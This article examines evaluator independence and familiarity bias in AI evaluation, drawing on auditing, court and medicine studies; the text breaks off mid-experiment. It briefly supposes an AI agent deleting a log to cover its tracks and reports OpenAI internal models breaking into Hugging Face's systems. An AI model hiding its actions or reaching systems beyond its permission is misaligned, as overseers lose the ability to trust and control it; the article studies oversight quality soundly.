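# Evaluator independence and familiarity bias in judging AI systems

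## How an evaluator's position can bend a judgment

AI evaluation tests what AI systems can do and how safe they are. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, and governments, customers and the public use them to decide how far to trust it. The evaluator, who may be a person, an organisation or an AI model, is often close to the company that built the system. Some evaluators work for the developer, some would like to, and many could not do the work unless the developer gave them access. Evaluator independence means freedom from ties that could sway the judgment, both in fact and as a reasonable outsider would see it. Familiarity bias means a shift in judgment caused by closeness to a developer, earlier exposure to a model, or assumptions shared with its makers.

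### Who judges AI systems

A developer's own staff are a model's first evaluators, and usually its only ones for much of its development. Developers also pay raters to compare answers and mark the better one, and members of the public do much the same when they vote on leaderboards. AI judges, which are models that score AI outputs, have taken over some of this scoring. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute), describes a typical arrangement in which language models grade open-ended answers against rubrics written by subject experts, and staff calibrate these graders against human experts' scores.

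A third-party evaluation comes from an organisation that neither built the system nor is buying it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names three such organisations: METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. METR's team members are embedded evaluators, with access to Anthropic's internal systems much like an employee's. Governments also run institutes, and ten of these have carried out joint tests, though their roles in such tests can differ greatly. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from annotating data to designing tasks, with no record of it running a model.

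Nearly all outside evaluators need something from the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators could only send a model prompts and read its answers. They relied on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

### Three sources of bias

An evaluator's ties to the developer are the most visible source of bias. They include money, equity, past or hoped-for employment, friendship and reliance on the developer for access. A tie becomes a conflict of interest when it gives the evaluator a reason to prefer one verdict.

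Prior exposure to a model can bias even a rater with no link to its developer. The rater may have come to like the model's style after using it every day for a year, or may have read the developer's published scores before assigning their own.

Assumptions are harder for an evaluator to notice when the developer shares them. The two may agree, before any test, about which dangers matter and what would count as evidence of them. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported attacks on some third-party evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has heavily funded work on AI risk. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, warn of "ideological capture" as well as capture by industry.

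Each source of bias calls for its own remedy. Selling shares removes a financial tie but not the familiarity that comes from a year of daily use. Blinding, which means not telling evaluators whose system they are judging, helps against prior exposure and some effects of ties, but not when two parties agree on the wrong test. The obvious remedy for that is an evaluator who thinks differently. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to bring in several organisations with differing viewpoints and to let them publish their disagreements.

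### Five threats to independence

Accountants have worked on this problem for longer than AI evaluators have, and their vocabulary carries over well. The profession's international ethics board, IESBA (2025), sorts the circumstances that endanger an accountant's judgment into five threats:

- Self-interest: a financial or other interest improperly influences the judgment. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, invents an evaluator to whom the developer offers, in mid-evaluation, a job at four times the salary plus equity. Bak-Coleman's complaint is that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent third-party evaluation, misses pending offers of this kind.
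- Self-review: the evaluator has to judge work that the evaluator, or a colleague, did earlier. A firm that helps a developer build its safeguards and then audits them is in this position. One caveat from the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) was that no organisation should do both for the same model.
- Advocacy: the evaluator promotes the client's position so far that objectivity suffers. An AI case would be an evaluator who defends a developer's safety policy before a legislature and must later report whether the policy worked.
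- Familiarity: a long or close relationship makes the evaluator too sympathetic, or too ready to accept the client's work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant that close to a client would probably have to step aside. The disclosure establishes the closeness, and leaves open whether any finding changed because of it.
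- Intimidation: real or perceived pressure deters the evaluator from acting objectively. Researchers who probe models without a developer's blessing risk losing their access or receiving legal threats, as Adan and colleagues note.

One circumstance can pose several threats at once. *Exploring the IESBA Code*, from the International Federation of Accountants, presents a teaching case in which an accountant suspects bribery behind a new business plan. The chief executive promises bonuses if the team gets it done, "whatever it takes", and layoffs may follow if it fails. The bonus creates a self-interest threat, and the demand adds an intimidation threat. Future access to models can pose both threats to an AI evaluator, because the developer can offer it as a reward or withdraw it as a punishment, and need not mention it in either case.

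A threat in this sense is a circumstance, so an evaluator can face one and still judge correctly. IESBA therefore distinguishes independence of mind, meaning that no compromising influence affects the conclusion, from independence in appearance, meaning that a reasonable and informed third party would see no reason to doubt it. Outsiders can check independence in appearance by looking at an evaluator's contracts and career, but they need evidence about the evaluator's judgments to assess independence of mind.

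### Where the bending happens

An evaluation involves discretion at four or more points. Kalkar and colleagues observe that frontier companies largely control the process, from choosing what to assess to interpreting the results.

The choice of what to test can bias an evaluation before anyone judges the results. If nobody tests a model for skill at deception, the evaluation will not show whether it has that skill. The timing of reviews can also introduce bias. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that a developer who decides when a review happens may invite outsiders mainly when it expects good news. The public record would then favor the developer even if every evaluator were fair.

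Evaluators also have to judge how much effort to put into drawing out abilities that a plain question does not reveal. They can rework the prompts, retrain the model on similar tasks, give it software tools or break through its safeguards. The AI Security Institute described three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, a standard round with manual work takes one to two weeks, and a deep investigation with full expert attacks takes several weeks. Evaluators move up a tier when the results so far look concerning or surprising. An evaluator who expects the model to be harmless is less easily concerned, and so may stop after the first tier and honestly report finding nothing alarming.

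Evaluators also have to interpret the evidence, and much of it is ambiguous. If an AI agent deletes a log file halfway through a task, it may have been tidying up or covering its tracks, and the transcript may support either reading.

Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings, and that developers sometimes do not name the outside evaluators they used. Charnock and colleagues would let a developer remove sensitive details from a report, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether the cuts affect the conclusions.

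Small biases at each point on this path can compound into a large one. As a hypothetical example, if each of the four points let through 80% of the unfavourable findings that reached it, readers would see about 41% (0.8⁴) of those an impartial process would have shown them.

### Why bias needs no dishonesty

Economists who modelled auditing long treated independence as a choice between auditing honestly and colluding with the managers. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that this model is psychologically mistaken and that deliberate corruption is probably the exception. People with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that supports it. When they cannot ignore contrary evidence, they examine it more critically than the rest, and each step feels to them like diligence. For example, an evaluator might spend two days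 checking whether an alarming result came from a faulty test but only ten minutes checking a reassuring one, and a colleague would see nothing improper in this.

Two further mechanisms in their account are relevant to AI evaluators. The first is escalation. An auditor lets a borderline practice pass one year, then a slightly worse one the next because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision, and eventually defends a clear violation. An evaluator who reviews successive models from one developer could slide in the same way. The second is that people are more willing to approve a biased proposal made by someone else than to make one themselves. An evaluator who reviews a developer's risk report, as METR has done several times for Anthropic, is approving or rejecting someone else's text. An evaluator who writes an assessment from scratch may be better protected, though that is an inference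 from auditing and laboratory tasks, and nobody in these sources has tested it on AI evaluators.

If Moore and colleagues are right, an evaluator's sincere assurance of objectivity is weak evidence of it, because a biased evaluator would sincerely say the same. Penalties for fraud would also fail to address most of the problem. Their argument, which draws on psychological experiments and the history of accounting scandals, gives good reason to expect some bias but doesn't establish how large it is in any particular field.

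### Measuring the effect

To put a size on the bias, one needs a comparison. Let tied and untied evaluators judge the same evidence on the same scale, with higher scores more favourable to the developer. The effect of the tie is then

effect = mean judgment of tied evaluators − mean judgment of untied evaluators.

In an invented example, ten evaluators read the same 200 transcripts of an AI agent and rate its safety from 0 to 10. The five with a tie to the developer give 7, 8, 6, 8 and 7, a mean of 7.2. The five without one give 5, 7, 6, 6 and 5, a mean of 5.8. The difference is 1.4 points in the developer's favour.

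The scores also vary within each group because of random error. With five evaluators in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 0.2 to 2.6 points. With fifty in each group and the same means and spread, it would run from about 1.1 to 1.7. Adding evaluators averages out random error as long as their errors are independent, but it does not remove the 1.4-point effect, because every tied evaluator is biased in the same direction.

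Poor access produces a different error. Suppose the developer had withheld the most alarming transcripts, and both groups would have scored the agent two points lower if they had seen them. Both means would then be two points too high, and the difference between them would still be 1.4. Even evaluators whose independence is not in question can lack access. When METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's internal models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, they could not query the model involved, according to Charnock and colleagues. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the related point that tests on a finished model could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in that conclusion because it wants to become an embedded evaluator,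 but this does not affect the point about timing.

If tied and untied evaluators both lack skill, both groups will miss things, and the difference between them may stay the same. But skill and ties tend to go together in AI, because many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them. The five tied evaluators may have correctly recognised that some of the frightening transcripts came from a badly built test. The 1.4-point difference would then reflect their expertise, and the untied group would be wrong. The difference in means cannot show which group is right. To find out, researchers need material with a known answer, such as flaws they planted themselves.

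The same subtraction can measure the effect of prior exposure by comparing evaluators who have used the model with newcomers. It can measure the effect of a shared assumption only if the comparison group lacks that assumption. If both groups hold it, the difference is zero even though both may be wrong. Because the evidence is the same for both groups, the subtraction measures only differences in how they interpret it. To detect differences in effort, researchers would have to give both groups the same model and the same amount of time, then compare what they find. Bias in the choice of tests or in publication shows up only in records of what evaluators left untested or unpublished.

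In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces many links among the Forum's twelve member organisations. For example, the chief executive of one member, Guidelight, formerly advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Such a link affects whether an evaluator appears independent and helps readers see where to check for bias, but it doesn't show what the same people would have concluded without it. Moore and colleagues compare this problem to proving that smoking caused a particular smoker's lung cancer, which is difficult because too many other things differ from case to case. For the same reason, failing to prove that any single audit was biased doesn't show that the auditors were unbiased.

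An experiment can separate the effect of an evaluator's tie to the developer from other differences between evaluators by assigning the tie at random. If chance decides which evaluators believe that the developer hired them, the two groups will be alike on average in skill, access and temperament, so a difference in their judgments larger than chance would produce must come from the assignment. The effect outside the laboratory could still be larger or smaller, because an afternoon's tie is weaker than one built on years of salary, friendship and hoped-for access, while real evaluators have reputations to protect and volunteers do not.

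## Experiments and records from auditing, courts and medicine

Researchers in older fields have run experiments of this kind on working professionals. The most informative one studied pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Pollution has a true level that someone else can measure a few days later, so the researchers could tell which audit reports were wrong as well as which ones disagreed.

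### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Under the original system each plant chose and paid its own auditor, which visited three times a year, sampled the waste water and boiler fumes, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile works, the most common kind of plant in the study, would cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

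Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the arrangement. Of 473 plants, chance put 233 under new rules for two years and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- A lottery matched auditors to plants, so a plant could neither pick a lenient firm nor drop a strict one.
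- Auditors drew a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the sampling and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made surprise visits, called back-checks, to measure a random 20% of the readings again. They tested the same pollutants at the same spots, typically ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well a firm's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of firms earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

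Late in the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the plants' auditors. Those auditors had reported airborne particles within the legal limit at 93% of plants, and in a narrow band just below it at 73%. The colleges' back-checks found 59% of the plants over the limit.

The same comparison works for all pollutants together. Take the share of audit readings within the limit and subtract the share of back-check readings within it. Under the old rules the difference was 28.8 percentage points, since only 55.7% of the back-checks were within the limit while about 84.5% of the audits were. Under the new rules it was about 5.4 points. The effect of the reform on false reports is therefore

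5.4 − 28.8 = −23.4 percentage points,

a cut of 81%. Subtracting the back-checks matters because the new rules might also have made plants cleaner, and cleaner plants would have changed the audit readings even if the auditors had gone on misreporting. Some false reporting survived. Among plants under the new rules, 39% of audits still put airborne particles in the band just below the limit, against 14% of back-checks.

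In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, which differed in who hired the auditors and who might check their readings. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new rules. The gap therefore did not arise simply because better auditors joined the new scheme.

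The plants also responded, cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the fall to 0.11 standard deviations, so a few extreme readings influence the average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, puts the reduction at 28%, a figure that the article's main text does not use. According to J-PAL, Gujarat made random assignment a statewide rule in 2015.

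The sample was too small to test the parts of the package separately, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The parts probably also depend on one another. An auditor paid a higher fee could still invent the readings if nobody checked them. If checks were the only change, plants would still hire their own auditors, and a reputation for leniency would still be valuable to a firm. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the work. The bonus may have had some effect of its own, because reported pollution under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began. But the bonus was introduced for every plant in the new scheme at once, so the jump could have another cause.

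The 29-point gap itself should not be applied to AI evaluation, because it measures fabricated data in a market where the usual price did not cover the cost of the work, and there is no comparable evidence of fabrication by evaluators of frontier models. The failure of the old safeguards is more relevant. A cap on tenure and the threat of losing a licence did little while the audited party could choose its auditor, and AI developers can generally choose theirs. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that would stop AI companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

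Gujarat's remedy would be harder to copy in AI evaluation. Random assignment needs interchangeable evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all trained to take the same samples, while the few organisations that can test frontier models have different specialities. Back-checks would suit some work, because a second team could rerun an automated test on the same version of a model if the developer allowed it. They would help less with judgments such as whether a model meant to deceive its user, because no instrument can measure that.

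### Choosing an auditor and paying one

In most markets the party that pays the auditor also chooses it, so the effect of payment, which critics often focus on, is hard to separate from the effect of selection. Pensamiento and Valdés separated the two in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*. Participants played firms and auditors in a game modelled on inspections of suppliers' social responsibility. A firm's practices were either good or poor, and the auditor saw ambiguous evidence about them before reporting which they were. In one version the firm chose and paid the auditor, in another it only paid, and in a third it did neither. The evidence was equally favourable in all three, implying an average probability of 54% that the firm's practices were good.

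| Arrangement | Favourable reports, first study | Favourable reports, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Firm chooses and pays | 74% | 69% |
| Firm only pays | 60% | 64% |
| Firm does neither | 64% | 62% |

Payment alone had no detectable effect on auditors' reports. Auditors chosen by the firm reported more favourably, mainly when the evidence was bad. In the second study, when the evidence suggested that poor practices were more likely, these auditors still gave a favourable report 42% of the time, compared with about 20% for the others. Firms also chose lenient auditors more often. In the first study, an auditor whose past reports were favourable more than 80% of the time was chosen in 65% of rounds, while stricter auditors were chosen in 34% to 42%.

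Pensamiento and Valdés also asked the auditors how likely the firm was to be good. Those the firm had chosen gave no higher estimates than the others. They seem to have known that the evidence was poor and reported favourably anyway, to repay the firm for choosing them. This fits poorly with Moore and colleagues' account, in which a stake in the outcome changes what the auditor believes. The game may have left little room for self-deception, though, because its evidence came as simple signals with calculable odds. An evaluator can much more easily interpret an AI agent's transcript in whatever way is convenient.

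The result is tentative. The first study had only 100 auditors, mostly about 20 years old. In the second, the overall differences could have arisen by chance and were clear only at low odds or after statistical adjustment. The fee was also a one-off sum of game tokens, whereas an AI evaluator that gets half its income from one developer has more reason to worry about the next payment. The experiment therefore doesn't show that developer funding is harmless. It does suggest that a developer could keep paying for evaluations and remove much of the problem by letting someone else choose the evaluator.

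### Forensic experts and the side that hires them

Courts provide a cleaner test of judgment, because the experts in the main experiment only had to read and score. American prosecutors and defence lawyers hire psychologists and psychiatrists to assess whether sex offenders are likely to reoffend, and opposing experts tend to disagree in the direction that favours the side that hired them. This may be because lawyers choose experts already known to be harsh or lenient, or because of an allegiance effect, in which experts tend to reach findings that favour the side or theory they are attached to.

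Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tried to separate these explanations in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They offered experienced practitioners a two-day workshop on the relevant tests. In exchange, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the experts agreed to do some paid consulting. The 108 experts who took part all scored the same case files. The researchers deceived some into thinking that the prosecution had hired them and others into thinking that the defence had. Because the experts were assigned to a side at random, lawyers' selection of experts could not explain a difference in scores.

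The experts still scored in favour of their supposed employers. The largest effect was d = 0.85, where d is the difference between the group means divided by the spread of scores within the groups. At that size, the average expert on the prosecution side scores an offender higher than about 80% of the experts on the defence side. Palo Alto University notes in a summary for practitioners that the bias was stronger on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which asks experts to judge traits, than on the Static-99R, which is more structured and leaves less to judgment.

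Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports an average gap of about three points on the checklist, which runs to 40, and says that opposing experts differed by more than six points in nearly a third of pairings. Some of those large gaps would occur without any allegiance. If a three-point gap corresponds to d = 0.85, individual scores have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If scores also follow a bell curve, chance alone would put the prosecution's expert more than six points above the defence's in about 11% of pairs, and a three-point average bias would more than double that, to about 27%.

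The contrast between the two instruments should transfer to AI evaluation. Reading transcripts for signs of deception resembles the checklist, while counting how many programming tasks a model solved resembles the structured scale, so evaluators' ties should matter more when they read transcripts. The size of the effect is harder to transfer. The experiment compared two opposed sides without a neutral group, so its gap combines a pull towards harshness with a pull towards leniency. An AI evaluator usually has a tie to only one side, and if the two pulls were equal, the shift would be about half as large. On the other hand, the forensic experts formed their attachment very quickly, with a client they had no history with.

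Later findings are less consistent. *The use of alternative scenarios in assessing the reliability of victims' statements* (2023) reviews three experiments by Sauerland and colleagues, in which students judged an allegation of child abuse after reading a letter from the prosecutor or the defence. Students working for the defence found the allegation less reliable each time, with a medium effect (d = 0.47). But the letters also highlighted evidence that helped the sender, so the effect mixes allegiance with persuasion. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) found no significant difference in credibility ratings, but participants on the defence side put more stress on evidence against the statement. An evaluator could likewise reach a sound verdict on an AI system but write a report that emphasises whatever suits the developer, and a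 study that recorded only verdicts would miss this.

A popular technique for reducing bias, asking experts to consider explanations other than the one they favour, has had mixed results. The 2023 review counts three studies in which it reduced bias and at least three in which it did not. The review's own two experiments, with 150 and 205 students, found no effect on how reliable the students judged the testimony to be. A structured version, in which people weigh each piece of evidence against several hypotheses, made no significant difference in Otzipka and Volbert's study. AI evaluators may have other reasons to write down rival explanations of a result, but the practice does not reliably prevent bias from an evaluator's ties.

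Records from real practice are consistent with the experiments, though they are weaker evidence. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey of 109 experts. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour ways of reporting the same score that conveyed the lowest possible risk. AI evaluators have similar latitude when they choose between reporting "succeeded in 3% of attempts" and "succeeded at least once".

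### Disclosing a conflict

If a tie can't be removed, the usual fallback is to disclose it. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah) notes that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. This approach relies on readers discounting the advice by about the right amount, and on advisers not changing their advice because they have disclosed the tie.

Both assumptions failed in an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Volunteers estimated the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance, with a suggestion from an adviser who had studied the jar closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, and this conflict of interest was disclosed to only some of the volunteers they advised. Advisers suggested about $16 on average when they were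 paid for accuracy, about $20 when they had a hidden conflict and about $24 when they had a disclosed one. Volunteers who knew of the conflict discounted the advice more heavily, but by less than the advisers had inflated it. Their final estimates were about a dollar higher than those of volunteers whose advisers had a hidden conflict.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect readers to discount their advice, as a seller raises the asking price before haggling. They may also feel morally licensed to do so because the reader has been warned. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same team tested both mechanisms and found that each could make disclosed advice more biased.

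Some other laboratories find that feedback, sanctions or professional norms keep disclosure from backfiring. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that disclosure tends to work in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Their criticism deserves weight, although Cain is defending his own earlier finding. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave advisers in a similar coin-jar task a reputation to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

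That last condition may not hold for AI evaluation. Competition keeps advisers honest when the client wants the truth, but an evaluator's client is often the developer, which may prefer good news. The public relies on the report but does not hire the evaluator, so it cannot switch to another one.

The experiments' findings about readers apply to AI evaluation better than their findings about advisers. A reader of METR's disclosure about its staff's social ties cannot tell whether to discount its findings by nothing, a tenth or a half. Unlike the advisers, METR gets no bonus for a high number, and its readers include specialists who can check parts of its reasoning. It is unknown whether disclosure makes AI evaluators more lenient. Even if it does, a public record of ties would let researchers compare evaluators who have ties with those who don't.

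### Sponsors and favourite theories in medicine

Medicine has the largest body of records. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, combined 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

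The usual checks of trial quality did not account for the difference, and sponsored trials were, if anything, better at blinding. The difference may come from decisions those checks do not cover, such as testing a new drug against a weak rival, choosing a flattering outcome to measure or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. Companies spending their own money may also pick drugs that are more likely to work, which would produce a difference without bias. Because sponsors were not assigned at random, the review shows a dependable association but cannot establish how much of it is due to bias.

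AI developers have the same opportunities when they influence what outsiders test and publish. Trial registries give medicine a partial check that AI mostly lacks, because they can reveal studies that began but were never reported.

Attachment to an idea, like money, can influence an evaluator. Researchers who compare two forms of psychotherapy often have a favourite, perhaps because they developed it or trained in it. Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, pooled 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of about 0.26 between a researcher's allegiance and results in favour of the preferred treatment. Squaring the correlation shows that about 7% of the variation in results is associated with allegiance. Allegiance may not be the cause, since a therapist who has seen a treatment work has good reason to prefer it.

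Allegiance in psychotherapy research is the closest parallel to assumptions that evaluators and developers share, though a loose one. A psychotherapy trial compares two treatments, each with its own supporters, and readers can usually find out who those supporters are. AI evaluation may have no rival camp running the same test. Allegiance to a theory can also bias an evaluator against the developer. For example, an evaluator who has argued for years that advanced models will deceive their makers has a stake in finding deception.

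Credit ratings allow a better comparison than most records do. Rating agencies usually charge the companies they rate, but some charge investors instead. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by one agency of each kind. The ratings diverged more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. In a similar comparison for AI, a developer-funded evaluator and one with other funding would assess the same model with the same access.

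### Long relationships

The evidence on auditor tenure is more mixed, because a long relationship brings knowledge along with closeness. An auditor in its first year has to learn how the client's business works and where errors could go unnoticed. Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002), in *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports*, found lower-quality accounts in the first two or three years of a relationship than in the medium term, and no decline after nine years or more. Carey and Simnett (2006), in *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality*, studied the individual partners in charge of audits in Australia and found that those with long tenure were less likely to warn that a troubled company might fail.

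Both results can be right. A firm accumulates files, methods and specialists, while a partner also develops a personal relationship with the client's finance director. If so, an AI evaluation organisation could stay with a developer for years and change the people who lead the work, though neither study tested this. Both studies also rely on records in which clients and auditors had chosen each other. A company with clean accounts may keep its auditor for longer, which would make long tenure look better than it is.

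Compulsory rotation removes some of that problem. Italy long required listed companies to change audit firms after nine years, and Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta found in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* that auditors became more cautious in the three years before the change. If familiarity steadily weakened judgment, they should have become less cautious. The approaching end of the contract might explain the result, because an auditor who can't be renewed has less reason to please the client, and a successor will soon inspect the work.

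Another Italian reform helps explain why tenure matters. Mayors used to choose the professional auditors who oversaw their town's budget. In 2011 the government replaced this with a lottery, which took effect in each town when its current auditor's three-year term ended. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, used the staggered dates to compare towns that had switched with towns that had not yet done so. The lottery cut many ties between auditors and towns at once. The share of auditors reappointed for a second term fell from 57% to 1%, the share living in the town they audited from 31% to under 1%, and the share with the same surname as a local politician from 7% to 1%. Net budget surpluses rose by 8% and debt repayments by 9%, mostly because towns got better at collecting property tax.

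Vannutelli found that the lottery had larger effects in towns whose last chosen auditor had been in a first term, and could still be reappointed, than in towns whose auditor had been in a second. Second-term auditors had known the mayor for longer, so replacing them should have helped more if familiarity were the main problem. The evidence is only suggestive, but it points to the hope of future work as a source of bias. Social closeness also seems to have mattered, since the gains came mainly from towns whose new auditor lived at least an hour away.

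These outcomes don't directly measure whether the auditors' verdicts were accurate. Municipal auditors advise on the budget as well as check it, so a town's larger surplus could come from better advice as well as from tougher judgment. The lottery also brought almost 14,000 new auditors into the pool, and in small towns the improvement came largely from these newcomers. In 2019 the large municipalities won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

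The lottery's effects also grew with the auditor's expertise, which Vannutelli interprets as a possible trade-off between bias and information. Duflo and colleagues similarly qualify their own reform, suggesting that assignments of more than a year may work better when an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs.

AI evaluators face a severe version of this problem. An embedded evaluator may need months to learn a developer's internal tools, and someone who has studied several of its models will notice changes that a newcomer would miss. Some of that knowledge goes out of date with each new model, so the benefit of a long stay may level off sooner than it does in accounting, though nobody has measured when. The Italian evidence suggests that giving an evaluator a fixed term of several model releases, with guaranteed access throughout and no option for the developer to renew it, could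 keep some of the knowledge without the worst incentive.

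## Experiments on human raters: labels, expectations and prior use

The forensic experts in the American experiment believed that one side had hired them. Raters who have no such tie may still be influenced by a model's name, its reputation or their own long use of it. Experimenters can randomly assign a label or an expectation in a few minutes. Randomly assigning months of use is much harder, so the evidence on prior use comes mostly from people who chose their own tools.

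### How a blind comparison works

In a paired-comparison study, a rater reads two answers to the same question and says which is better, and the researchers count how often each system wins. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) used this method to compare four systems. For each question, the researchers randomly chose two of the four systems and randomly labeled their answers A and B. The evaluators compared the answers on qualities such as accuracy and completeness, using a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". They were not told which systems were in the study. The statistical analysis followed a plan fixed in advance and was also done with the systems' names hidden.

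Randomising the order of answers prevents a habit of favouring the first one from helping one system. Hiding the systems' names removes the effect of reputation, but the answers can still contain clues to which system wrote them. The clinical study treated its comparisons of answers with citations as secondary, because systems cite different sources in different styles and a rater might work out the vendor. Someone who uses one model every day may recognise its headings or its way of opening a reply. Even a rater who recognises nothing may prefer the style they are used to, so blinding only partly removes the effect of familiarity.

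Asking raters to guess the source is one way to check whether the blinding worked, but the answers are hard to interpret. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people who saw unlabelled art tended to credit the works they liked to humans, regardless of who or what had made them. A rater who admires one AI company could likewise assume that the better answer came from its model. Guesses and preferences would then be linked even if the rater formed the preference first. Counting how often the guesses are right is more informative.

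### Changing only the label

Researchers measure the effect of a label by keeping the output the same and changing the name attached to it. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in 99 styles. They asked GPT-4 to write its own versions in 30 of those styles. They randomly assigned 556 people to see no labels, true labels or swapped labels. Each person judged five pairs of passages, choosing the one in each pair that better matched the intended style.

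| Labels | Share of choices that went to GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| True | 47.8% |
| Swapped, so that GPT-4's passage appeared as Queneau's | 61.5% |

The label effect is the difference between the last two rows, 61.5 − 47.8 = 13.7 percentage points. Without labels, readers slightly preferred GPT-4's passages, and true labels removed that preference.

Some of the effect may be due to Queneau's fame, because the labels contrasted a celebrated author with "GPT-4". Haverals and Martin found a similar bias when they repeated the experiment with neutral wording, but they tested only AI judges that time.

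Judgments of logic can be right or wrong, while judgments of style are a matter of taste, so a test with logical fallacies can show whether a label makes readers less accurate. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) gave 505 people comments that contained logical fallacies. People fell for the fallacies more often when the comments were labeled as human-written.

Labels barely affect how persuasive a source is, apparently even when they lower people's stated opinion of it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that policy messages persuaded people about equally well whether the label named an expert AI model, a human expert or nobody. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 Americans debate GPT-4o, introduced as either an American or a Chinese chatbot. Before the conversation,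 people placed less human-like trust in the "Chinese" chatbot, though they trusted its functioning equally. Its arguments then changed their minds just as much.

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) raises the related difficulty that a rating given after the fact cannot show whether a label changed what people perceived or what they were willing to say. Blinding raters to the label would correct both effects, whereas urging them to be candid could correct only the second.

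Most of these experiments compare human work with AI work. The effect may be weaker for evaluators of frontier models, who know that all the output they judge came from an AI. In an experiment that the same paper reviews, an AI label lowered trust in identical Airbnb profiles only when readers believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing. The effect of labels that name a better or worse model is more relevant to people who evaluate AI models.

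### Expecting a better or worse model

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, ran an experiment with 162 people and six models from the GPT and Claude families. Each person first saw a page that named a model and gave scores for its reasoning, speed and creativity. The researchers randomly chose whether the page described the model the person would actually use, a more capable one or a less capable one. For example, a person using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5. Everyone then worked with their model on three tasks: recreating a target image, writing a message to an employer and inventing funny acronyms.

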